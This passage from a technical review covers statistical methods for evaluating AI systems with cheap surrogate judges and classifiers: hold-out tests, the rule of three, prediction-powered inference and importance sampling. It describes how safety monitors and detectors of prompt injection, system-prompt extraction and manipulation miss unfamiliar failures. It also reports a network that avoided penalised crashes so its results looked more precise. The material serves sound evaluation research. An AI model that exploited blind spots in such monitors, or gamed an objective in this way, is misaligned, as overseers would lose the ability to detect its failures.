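Suppose the surrogate in the invented example has never seen this kind of harm and predicts 0.1 for the 100 harmful outputs. These predictions are far below the 0.9 threshold, so the full evaluation never runs on those outputs. The formula is still correct, but *E* is now 0.0081 and the required margin is about 2.6. Since scores range only from 0 to 1, the evaluator would have to run the full evaluation on every output.

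A random test of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of including none of the harmful ones. The surrogate's measured error would then be zero, and the evaluator probably wouldn't realise that the surrogate misjudges harmful outputs.

The remedy therefore works when missed failures are near misses, as is common in engineering problems where the score changes smoothly with the input. It fails when the surrogate is confidently wrong, for example when harm appears in an unfamiliar style, as in the stories that misled one of the judges in the previous section. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers slightly disturbed the numerical input to a safety detector. The detector's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing, but its average confidence fell by only 14%.

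### Surrogates that choose their next test

Later methods let the surrogate choose which full evaluations to run and retrain it on the results. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, survey dozens of these methods. One of the best known relies on a Gaussian process's estimate of its own uncertainty. For each candidate input, it calculates

*U* = distance of the predicted score from the threshold / predicted standard deviation

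A small *U* means the verdict is in doubt. The method runs the full model on the input with the smallest *U*, refits the surrogate and repeats until *U* is above 2 for every candidate. At that point, each verdict has less than a 2.3% chance of being wrong, provided the surrogate's uncertainty estimates are right. Moustapha and colleagues report that this rule usually stops later than necessary. Another option is to stop when the failure rate settles down, but this can end the search too early if the first surrogate is very inaccurate.

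A method that chooses its test inputs from a random pool can miss very rare failures because the pool may not contain any. A pool of 10,000 random inputs has only a 1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million failure. Moustapha and colleagues compared 39 combinations of methods on 20 problems, with failure rates from 3% down to about one in eight million. They stress the value of combining surrogates with sampling methods designed for rare events.

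These methods have to divide their budget between refining the surrogate near the threshold and exploring elsewhere. Moran and Morato (2025), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning*, found that common selection rules worked better on some problems than on others, and that rules that adjusted the balance during the search were more dependable. Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation*, build extra surrogates for the region around the threshold, which reduces the number of full runs needed there.

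Extra accuracy near a known threshold doesn't help find a separate group of failures elsewhere. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, point out that an earlier adaptive method can miss such a group if its first samples are not varied enough. Their own method keeps drawing some inputs from the original distribution, so in the long run it reaches every region. But they aim for budgets of a few hundred full evaluations, and if the separate group contains one input in 10,000, 300 random draws have only about a 3% chance of reaching it.

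In all of these studies, each input is a list of numbers, such as loads and material strengths. The methods may work less well on language models, because two prompts that differ by one word can get very different responses.

### Holding out whole types of failure

The best protection against confident errors is to test the surrogate on kinds of failure that were absent from its training data. The evaluator first collects known failures from earlier tests, reported incidents and deliberate attacks. If the target model fails too rarely to supply any, the evaluator can use failures from weaker models. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Their simulated humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, so they trained a failure predictor on earlier versions that fell more often. They note that this won't work if the final agent fails in completely different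 ways.

The evaluator then sorts the failures into types, trains the surrogate on all types but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each type. The usual random split puts examples of every type in both the training and test sets, so it can greatly overstate how well the surrogate handles types of failure it wasn't trained on.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts to test classifiers that distinguish the two using a language model's internal activations. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one dataset at a time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well with random splits by recognising a dataset's style. Another classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

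Holding out one dataset can still leave similar failures in the training data, so the evaluator should exclude from training every dataset that contains the same type of failure. Accuracy can also drop much more than Fomin measured. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested similar classifiers and found accuracy above 98% on familiar data, but 15 to 99 percentage points lower on new data.

Even a change of topic can make a classifier unreliable. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) made language models manipulate users in ten ways, such as by covertly promoting products, and then moved each kind of manipulation to a new topic. For several of the ten, the classifiers' F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell below 0.15 out of 1. The classifiers also flagged many harmless responses whose wording resembled that of the manipulative ones.

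Some detectors pass this kind of test. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training and raised no false alarms. All four families were attempts to extract the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the model, so the unseen attacks may have had a lot in common with those used in training. The result is good evidence that the detector can catch new ways of stealing a system prompt, but not that it can catch other kinds of attack.

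A careful hold-out also removes indirect clues. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) removes each attack family from both the training data and the examples shown to language-model detectors. It also holds out harmless sessions from the same computers, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the computer. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had 16 models answer the same questions and kept all the answers to each question in the same data split. Otherwise, a classifier could learn which questions usually get harmful answers instead of learning to judge the answers.

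The evaluator should also keep some models entirely out of the training data, because a new model may fail in a different style. Jeon and colleagues tested their classifiers on answers from four models, but two of those had also supplied training answers. A stricter test would have used only new models, including some stronger than any in the training data, since a surrogate may fail to extrapolate to stronger models.

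### Reporting the sensitivity

An estimate of sensitivity can be very uncertain when there are few known failures. If a surrogate catches 80 of 100 known failures, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%. If it catches 8 of 10, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. Even a surrogate that catches all 10 could have a true sensitivity as low as 74%.

These intervals are too narrow if many of the failures are related, for example if they come from rewordings of the same prompt. One solution is to recalculate the result many times on random selections of whole groups of related cases, as *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* does, and use the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty.

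The evaluator should also report sensitivity separately for each type of failure. A surrogate that catches all 80 examples of one type and none of the 20 examples of another has an overall sensitivity of 80%, but is useless for the second type. The evaluator has to fix the threshold before the final test, and sensitivity in that test may be lower than planned. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, but caught only 68% in the test.

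Testing a surrogate on known failures can't show whether it misses types of failure that nobody has thought of, so the evaluator also needs to run the full evaluation on a random sample of the cases the surrogate passed. When failures are rare, this sample has to be large. In the million-output example, a sample of 30,000 passed outputs has about a 55% chance of containing none of the 20 missed failures.

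### The rule of three

A test that finds no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in *n* trials, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If there is one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the evaluator needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to show its self-driving car crashes less than once in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the car would have to drive about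 300 million miles without a crash.

A clean sample of passed outputs may prove little. Under the rule, if 30,000 passed outputs contain no failures, the failure rate among all passed outputs could still be 1 in 10,000. That would mean the surrogate missed about 100 failures in the full million and caught 80, so its sensitivity could be as low as 44%.

The rule also limits claims about false alarms. The detector of system-prompt attacks raised none on about 1,000 harmless prompts in each round of testing. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about 3% of the alarms from a detector with that rate would be correct.

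Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, say that a test result applies to new cases if the test data had no influence on the model and the test includes enough cases, drawn independently from the same distribution as the new ones. Running 300 prompts 100 times each doesn't give 30,000 independent trials, because a prompt that gets a safe response once will probably get one again. Finding no failures on ordinary requests also doesn't put an upper limit on how often the model fails when someone is attacking it.

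A surrogate can reduce the human grading needed for such a test, but only as far as its sensitivity is known. Suppose the surrogate from the first example grades 30,000 new outputs and people check the roughly 30 it flags. If none is a real failure and the surrogate catches 80% of this model's failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(0.8 × 30,000), or 1 in 8,000. If it catches only 20%, the limit is 1 in 2,000, and if it catches none, the test sets no limit.

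## How to correct a surrogate with a small number of full evaluations

An evaluator can use a random sample of full evaluations to correct a surrogate as well as to test it. The evaluator compares the surrogate's results with the full results on the sample, estimates the error in the surrogate's average, and subtracts it.

### The debiased estimate

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 responses and calls 13.0% of them unsafe. People then grade a random 500 of the same responses and find 48 unsafe (9.6%). The judge flagged 66 of those 500 (13.2%), so its rate is about 3.6 points too high. Subtracting 3.6 from 13.0 gives a corrected estimate of 9.4%.

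If *g* is the surrogate's result for a case and *f* is the full evaluation's result, then

debiased estimate = average of *g* over all cases + average of (*f* − *g*) over the random sample

Averaged over all the samples the evaluator might draw, the second term equals the true average of *f* minus the true average of *g*. Adding the first term cancels the average of *g* and leaves the average of *f*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for every sample size.

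The proof doesn't depend on the surrogate's quality. If a judge calls every response safe, its average is zero and the formula reduces to the average of the human grades. If a judge guesses at random, it adds noise but no bias. "Unbiased" means that the errors cancel out over many possible samples, so any single estimate can still be far from the truth.

The proof depends on the sample being random, so an evaluator who has people check only the flagged responses can't use this formula. The surrogate also must not have learned from the sample. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns that even looking at a few disagreements and adjusting the judge's prompt counts as learning. The judge then fits those cases unusually well, and the correction is too small.

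### Prediction-powered inference and AIPW

Statisticians have called this method prediction-powered inference (PPI) since 2023, but Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang proposed essentially the same correction in 2018. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports that the 2018 version improved data efficiency by only about 10% with the automatic measures of text quality available that year.

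PPI is closely related to augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), an older method for data with missing values, which here are the full evaluations that nobody ran. With AIPW, the evaluator can give some cases a higher chance of a full evaluation than others. If *π* is a case's chance of a full evaluation, the case contributes *g* when the evaluator skips it and *g* + (*f* − *g*)/*π* when the evaluator checks it. If *π* is 1/20, each error the evaluator finds counts 20 times, to make up for similar cases that nobody checked.

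Zhang and colleagues used AIPW with equal chances to estimate a model's score on *N* benchmark items from *n* of them. Their formula simplifies to

average of *f* over the *n* items + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*) × (average of *g* over the other items − average of *g* over the *n* items)

This is the debiased estimate in another form, because the average of *g* over all *N* items is a weighted average of the two averages in the brackets. Because *g* was a regression fitted to the same *n* items, the estimate is not exactly unbiased, but it is consistent, meaning it approaches the true score as *n* grows. The correction explains why AIPW still worked for stronger models when most other benchmark predictors failed.

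### How many full evaluations the correction saves

A debiased estimate is worth having only if it is less noisy than a plain average of the full evaluations. To make sure that it is, the evaluator can give the surrogate a weight, *λ*:

average of *f* over the sample + *λ* × (average of *g* over all cases − average of *g* over the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula and a weight of 0 ignores the surrogate. The difference in brackets is zero on average, so any weight chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. If the surrogate has graded far more than *n* cases, the variance is close to

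(Var(*f*) − 2*λ* Cov(*f*, *g*) + *λ*² Var(*g*))/*n*

This is smallest when *λ* = Cov(*f*, *g*)/Var(*g*), where it equals

(1 − *ρ*²) × Var(*f*)/*n*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the surrogate's results and the true ones. The plain average has variance Var(*f*)/*n*, so the correction reduces variance as much as multiplying the sample size *n* by 1/(1 − *ρ*²) would.

| Correlation *ρ* | Worth this many times the data | Full evaluations saved |
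|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1.06 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 90% |

In simulations, Arawjo found gains of about 1.5 times at a *ρ*² of 0.4 and hardly any at 0.2, and therefore advises against using a judge with a *ρ*² below 0.2. The evaluator should apply the correction even if the judge seems very good. When Arawjo ran significance tests on uncorrected verdicts from a simulated judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, about 37% of the tests found a difference that did not exist, instead of the intended 5%.

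If the evaluator can also choose how many cases the surrogate grades, there is a best share to evaluate in full. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive it for the unweighted formula:

share = √((cost of *g*/cost of *f*) × *E*/(Var(*f*) − *E*))

*E* is the surrogate's mean squared error. *Remembering More, Risking More* compared a Claude judge with a person on 855 responses. For that judge, *E* is 0.046 and Var(*f*) is 0.088. If the judge costs a thousandth as much as a person, people should grade about one response in 30. The evaluation then costs about 45% less than having people grade everything to reach the same precision. If *E* is as large as Var(*f*), the unweighted surrogate isn't worth using.

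### The twice-the-data limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate at grading than the tested model is at its task, the correction can at most double the effective number of full evaluations, however many cases the judge grades. It can therefore save at most half of the full evaluations.

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and its mistakes are all false alarms. It then flags 200 answers, only half of which are wrong. The squared correlation between its flags and the model's actual errors is 0.44, so even in this case, adding the judge helps only as much as having 1.8 times as many full evaluations.

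The general argument starts by recalibrating the judge, so that each verdict becomes the probability that the answer is right. For a recalibrated judge,

*ρ*² = 1 − *E*/Var(*f*)

If the model gets a share *b* of the answers right, Var(*f*) is *b*(1 − *b*). The mean squared error *E* of a recalibrated judge is half its expected error rate. If the judge errs at least as often as the model, *E* is therefore at least (1 − *b*)/2, and

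*ρ*² ≤ 1 − 1/(2*b*) ≤ 1/2

In a safety test, *b* is the share of safe responses. The limit therefore applies to a model that responds safely 99% of the time unless the judge agrees with people on more than 99% of the model's responses. A better judge has a higher limit. If it makes *ε* mistakes for every unsafe response, the correction is worth at most 2/*ε* times the data. The Claude judge made 39 mistakes on responses that included 83 unsafe ones, so its limit is about 4.3 times the data. Its actual correlation was 0.79, which makes the correction worth 2.7 times the data.

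Dorner and colleagues also measured correlations on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. When the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The possible gain was larger when the judge gave probabilities, but still below two for models about as strong as the judge or stronger.

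The proof assumes that every case has the same chance of a full evaluation. In the invented example, an evaluator who knew that the judge never missed a wrong answer could check only the flagged answers, which would be as useful as having nine times the data. But nobody can know that the judge misses nothing without checking some of the answers it passed.

Fisch and Maynez (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combine the correction with sampling groups of cases separately. They expect an improvement when the judge is more accurate in some groups than in others. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much each step adds. They sorted responses into ten groups by the judge's score, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and averaged only the human grades. Adding the best fixed correction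 reduced the mean squared error by a further 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

### Why each model needs its own sample

Labels for one model may not correct the judge's errors on another. Evaluators sometimes reuse them through a different correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

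This works for a new model only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that they can change a lot. On biology questions, the denominator for one judge was 0.38 with answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 with answers from Gemma 3 12B. Sharing one set of labels between two models can produce a confident estimate that the worse model is better. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI with separate labels for each model remained reliable.

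When failures are rare, a tiny change in the surrogate's specificity can make the formula's estimate badly wrong. The previous section's surrogate has 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. If its specificity falls to 99.89% on a new model whose true failure rate is 100 in a million, the formula gives an estimate of 225 in a million when it relies on the old labels. If specificity rises to 99.91% instead, the estimate is negative.

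Two other methods also model the judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses them to build a hypothesis test, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes them in the estimate. For either method, it is safest to measure those rates on labeled outputs from the model under test.

### A saving of 6% on rare failures

In the million-output example, the surrogate flags 80 of the 100 failures along with about 1,000 safe outputs. For a failure rate *r*, a sensitivity *s* and a flagged share *m*, the squared correlation is

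*ρ*² = (*r*/(1 − *r*)) × (*s* − *m*)²/(*m*(1 − *m*))

With *r* = 0.0001, *s* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.00108, *ρ* is 0.24 and *ρ*² is 0.059, so a surrogate that catches four failures in five saves only about 6% of the full evaluations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly reports that the Rogan–Gladen correction has its largest advantage over human grading alone when the true rate is near 50%.

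Even this small saving requires the right weight, *λ*. The best value is 0.074, close to the share of flags that are real failures. With a weight of 1, the estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is ten times that of a plain average.

With a weight of 1 and a sample of 1,000 outputs, there is a 36% chance that the surrogate makes no mistakes on the sample. The correction is then zero, and the estimate is 1,080 failures in a million. One false alarm in the sample lowers the estimate to 80, and two lower it to −920. These estimates average out to 100, but none of them is much use on its own. Arawjo warns that PPI calculates the interval as if the judge were perfect when it makes no mistakes in the sample, and suggests adding one invented false alarm and one invented miss before the calculation.

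### Checking every flagged output

A better design treats the flagged and passed outputs separately. The evaluator runs the full evaluation on all 1,080 flagged outputs, which confirms 80 real failures, and on a random sample of the 998,920 outputs that the surrogate passed. The estimated total number of failures is 80 plus the sample's failure rate multiplied by 998,920.

The table compares this design with the others for a budget of 30,000 full evaluations. The true number of failures is 100.

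| Design | Standard error (failures) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 57 |
| Random sample, corrected with a weight of 1 | 182 |
| Random sample, corrected with the best weight | 55 |
| All flagged outputs, plus 28,920 passed ones | 26 |

Fully evaluating every output the surrogate flags reduces the variance by a factor of almost five. This can exceed the gain from doubling the data, because that limit applies only when all outputs have the same chance of a full evaluation.

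Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 missed failures, or about one in 50,000 passed outputs. By the rule of three, showing that the miss rate is below that level would take about 150,000 checks of passed outputs without a failure. At one minute per check, a person would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, compared with 18 hours for the flagged outputs. The evaluator would probably find a failure anyway, because a random 150,000 passed outputs would contain three on average.

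### Dividing a fixed budget

To estimate the total as precisely as possible, the evaluator should give each group a number of checks in proportion to

group size × standard deviation of the true results in the group

About 7.4% of the flagged outputs are failures, so their standard deviation is 0.26, and multiplying that by the number of flagged outputs gives 283. The standard deviation for the passed outputs is only 0.0045, but there are so many of them that the product is 4,470. The flagged outputs should therefore get about 6% of the checks and the passed ones 94%. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a similar rule for individual cases: the chance of a full evaluation is proportional to the square root of the surrogate's expected squared error. Cases above a certain level of uncertainty always get one.

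With 10,000 checks, the rule assigns about 600 to the flagged outputs. Checking all 1,080 flagged outputs instead keeps the standard error at about 47 failures and confirms every failure the surrogate found, which gives developers more examples to study. With 2,000 checks, checking all 1,080 would raise the standard error from 106 to 147. But both errors are larger than the true number of failures, so it is probably still better to check every flagged output and confirm the 80 failures among them.

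The rule for allocating checks depends on the miss rate, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. If they assume it is zero, the outputs the surrogate passed get no checks, and the estimate leaves out every missed failure. Liu and colleagues found that unequal allocation sometimes increased the error, because responses with confident scores got too few checks even though people's grades for them varied. A small pilot sample can help set the allocation, but it uses part of the budget. Pooling the pilot's labels with the later ones also made the intervals too narrow. In one set of tests, 95% intervals contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time.

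It is safer to decide first how many passed outputs to check, based on the limit the evaluator needs. In the table, 1,080 checks go to the flagged outputs and the rest go to a random sample of the passed ones.

| Total checks | Passed outputs checked | Chance of finding no missed failure | Upper limit on missed failures if none is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 920 | 98% | about 3,300 |
| 10,000 | 8,920 | 84% | about 340 |
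| 30,000 | 28,920 | 56% | about 100 |
| 150,000 | 148,920 | 4% | about 20 |

With 30,000 checks and no missed failure in the sample, the evaluator can report 80 confirmed failures and, with 95% confidence, no more than about 180 in total. If the sample contains a missed failure, it adds about 35 to the estimated total and raises the upper limit.

Suppose lowering the surrogate's threshold raises its sensitivity to 95% but reduces its specificity to 99%. The surrogate then flags about 10,100 outputs and misses only five failures. With the same 30,000 checks, the standard error of the estimated number of failures falls from 26 to about 16. But only 19,900 checks remain for the passed outputs, so if those checks find no failures, the surrogate could still have missed up to about 150, instead of 100. Lowering the threshold therefore improves the estimate of the number of failures but leaves fewer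 checks for showing that the surrogate missed few of them.

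## How to use a surrogate to find failures

An evaluator can also use a surrogate to score inputs before running the system on them, and run the full evaluation on those it rates most likely to cause a failure. Because every verdict comes from the full evaluation, a mistake by the surrogate can waste a run or miss a failure, but it doesn't cause a false report.

Some driving tests rely more on the surrogate. The baseline method in *SimFusion* (2026), which resembles Li and Xiu's, runs the simulator only when the predicted score is close to the pass mark. If the surrogate wrongly predicts a clear pass or a clear fail, the simulator never runs and the test reports the wrong result.

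### What random testing costs

One failure is enough to show that a problem exists, but estimating how often it occurs takes many more. If the true failure rate is *r*, the standard error after *n* random tests, as a share of *r*, is

relative error = √((1 − *r*)/(*n* × *r*))

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% requires about a million runs. Those runs would include about 100 failures, and the precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures. A failure rate ten times lower would require ten times as many runs.

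### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, the evaluator tests dangerous inputs more often than they occur in ordinary use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to make up for it. Suppose input *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in ordinary use and probability *q*(*x*) in the test, and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise. Then

estimated failure rate = average of (*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × *f*(*x*) over the *n* tests

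If the evaluator tests an input 100 times as often as it occurs, a failure on it counts as a hundredth of a failure. The expected value of each term is

Σ *q*(*x*) × (*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × *f*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) = *r*

Because *q*(*x*) cancels, the estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate that set *q* is poor. But *q*(*x*) must be above zero for every input that can cause a failure. Otherwise the first sum omits that input, and the estimate leaves out its failures.

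Suppose the surrogate marks 1% of inputs as risky and all the failures are among them. If the system fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs overall, it fails on 1 in 100 of the risky ones. An evaluator who tests only the risky inputs and gives each failure a weight of 0.01 can estimate the overall failure rate with a relative error of 10% after about 9,900 runs instead of a million.

The best *q* would draw only inputs that fail, in proportion to how often they occur. Every test would then give exactly *r*, so one test would be enough. Nobody can construct this *q* without already knowing the failure rate, as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out, but a surrogate can be used to approximate it.

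### When the surrogate rules out a region with failures

Now suppose that only 60% of the failures are among the risky inputs. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests on risky inputs will find about 60 failures and estimate a rate of 60 in a million, with a 95% interval of roughly 45 to 75. The true rate is still 100 in a million. The evaluator can't detect the error from these results, because none of the tests were outside the risky group.

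Giving the other inputs a tiny chance of selection makes the estimate unbiased but hardly ever improves it. If one test in 100,000 uses one of these inputs, a failure on it gets a weight of 99,000. Only about one evaluation in 250,000 would find such a failure, and its estimated failure rate would be an impossible 990%. Nearly all other evaluations would still give an estimate of about 60 in a million.

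*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proved that this can happen even when the input is a single number. Suppose the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails above 4 or below −3. The true failure rate is about 138 in 100,000. An evaluator who knows only about the failures above 4 might centre the test inputs on 4. After 10,000 tests, the estimate would be about 3 in 100,000 with a standard error of only 2%, although the true rate is more than 40 times higher.

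One way to avoid underestimating the probability of failure is to train a classifier that deliberately marks too large a region of inputs as dangerous. A weak classifier then makes the estimated upper limit on that probability too high instead of too low. The guarantee requires that any input more extreme than a failing one also fails. This assumption may be reasonable for sensor errors or speeds, but prompts to a language model have no such natural order.

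### Mixing in ordinary tests

A more general safeguard is to draw a fixed share *ε* of the tests from ordinary use and the rest from the inputs the surrogate recommends:

*q*(*x*) = *ε* × *p*(*x*) + (1 − *ε*) × *q*ₛ(*x*)

Here *q*ₛ is the distribution based on the surrogate. No weight can now exceed 1/*ε*, so a single surprising failure can't produce an absurd estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a mixture of this kind and notes that relying more on the surrogate concentrates tests where it predicts failures but reduces ordinary coverage.

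The table shows the trade-off for the invented example. The second column assumes that all the failures are among the risky inputs. The last two columns assume that 40% of the failures are elsewhere and that the evaluator runs 10,000 tests.

| Share of ordinary tests | Runs needed for a 10% error | Chance of finding a failure outside the risky group | Upper limit on failures outside it if none is found |
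|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,900 | 0% | none |
| 10% | 11,000 | 4% | 3,000 in a million |
| 50% | 19,700 | 18% | 600 in a million |
| 100% | 999,900 | 33% | 300 in a million |

When the surrogate is good, using half of the runs for ordinary tests doubles the number of runs needed, but that is still only 2% of what random testing needs. When the surrogate misses a region, a mixed test of this size will probably miss it too. If the evaluator does find a failure there, that single failure adds 200 in a million to the estimate. It is therefore best to report both the reweighted estimate and an upper limit on failures among the inputs that the surrogate rated as safe.

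### A predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues tested agents that drove a simulated racing car or kept a simulated humanoid upright. They trained a failure predictor on weaker versions of the same agent to predict whether the car would hit a wall or the humanoid would fall. The predictor received 12 numbers describing the track or the humanoid's initial pose, and how far the agent's training had progressed. The examples came from the agent's own training, so building the surrogate required no extra simulation.

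To search for a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the final agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. They used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. For the search, the table gives medians over five agents. For the estimate, it gives the number of runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence.

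| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs to find a failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Random runs to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 15-fold | 34-fold |

The predictor helped much less with estimating the failure rate, probably because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to account for all the common kinds of failure. The saving in time was also smaller than the saving in runs. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours with random tests and six minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it, which made the search 61 times faster overall.

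To make their estimates, the researchers accepted each random starting condition with probability *g*^*α*, where *g* is the predicted chance of failure. If the predictions are right, the best *α* is ½, because the same start doesn't always lead to the same outcome. A smaller *α* gives some protection when *g* is too low. If *g* is one in a million, they would accept the start once in a million draws with an *α* of 1, but once in a thousand with an *α* of ½.

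The humanoid predictor also compared each pose with the 32 most similar ones in its training data, and if none was close, it moved its predicted chance of failure towards 50%. This made unfamiliar poses look risky, so the evaluator was likely to test them. A predictor that rated unfamiliar inputs as safe would make the evaluator less likely to find new kinds of failure.

Better estimates also led to a better choice of agent. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training and picked the one with the lowest estimated failure rate. The version chosen by random testing typically failed once in 30,000 runs, and the one chosen with the predictor failed once in 100,000. The final version failed once in 50,000, so choosing by random testing was worse than keeping the final version.

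### Do weak and strong agents fail in similar places?

This method works only if the final agent's failures resemble those of its weaker versions, but they don't have to be identical. Uesato and colleagues also reran the exact starting conditions that had caused failures in training. The final driving agents and one of the five humanoid agents handled all of them, but still failed under other conditions. The predictor did better because it could identify new conditions that resembled the old failures.

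Some failures carry over even between very different agents. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* found mazes in which agents with good average scores never reached the goal. Other agents failed in the same mazes, including some with significantly different architectures.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, reused searches for failures between systems that differed by varying amounts. In one test, a simulated pedestrian learned to move so that a car would hit it. The car had a blind spot, which narrowed from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions. Reusing what the pedestrian had learned from earlier versions sometimes cut the training needed for the next by more than a factor of ten. In another test, agents moved around grids whose walls and goals were in different places. Reusing earlier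 searches could then take longer than starting afresh. Adding a step that learned to translate between the old and new grids made reuse the faster option, cutting training by up to half.

A strong agent can also fail where a weaker one succeeded. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran 4,547 situations from the training log of a simulated parking agent. The final agent passed 71 that an earlier version had failed, but failed 20 that an earlier version had passed. It failed about 64 in total, so almost a third of its failures were in situations the log recorded as safe. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but a predictor fitted to the log would have learned the wrong answer for all 20.

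Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* that tests built around one agent often work badly on an agent with a different design. Their method starts with a predictor trained on a stand-in agent and updates it with results from the agent under test. It also mixes in ordinary tests so that some runs still reach regions the predictor wrongly rates as safe.

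### Testing automated vehicles

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applies importance sampling to traffic. The cars around the automated vehicle mostly drive as people do, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network learns how likely that move should be. The network learns to choose tests rather than predict their results, so it isn't strictly a surrogate, but like a surrogate it can miss failures in a region it avoids.

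Most driving data contains no danger, so the researchers trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible. In a preliminary experiment on finding crashes, this filtering removed 99.3% of the time steps. The same network trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in about one in 6.3 million ordinary tests, each 400 metres long. Measuring this rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary tests but only 91,000 tests with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but their unequal weights made the estimate noisier. With equal weights, about 9,000 tests would have been enough. These counts exclude the simulation used to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores.

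Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision as more than 20 million ordinary tests on each. They used a simplified model of traffic because the realistic one would still have needed around 10,000 laps, so the saving of over 100,000-fold doesn't apply to realistic traffic.

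One version of the training produced an estimate that was too low. In that version, the network collected its own training data, so once it stopped trying a move that could cause a crash, it never learned about that crash again. The training also penalised crashes that had large weights, because they make the estimate noisy. The network could reduce the penalty by avoiding those crashes, which made the results look more precise but left out some of the danger.

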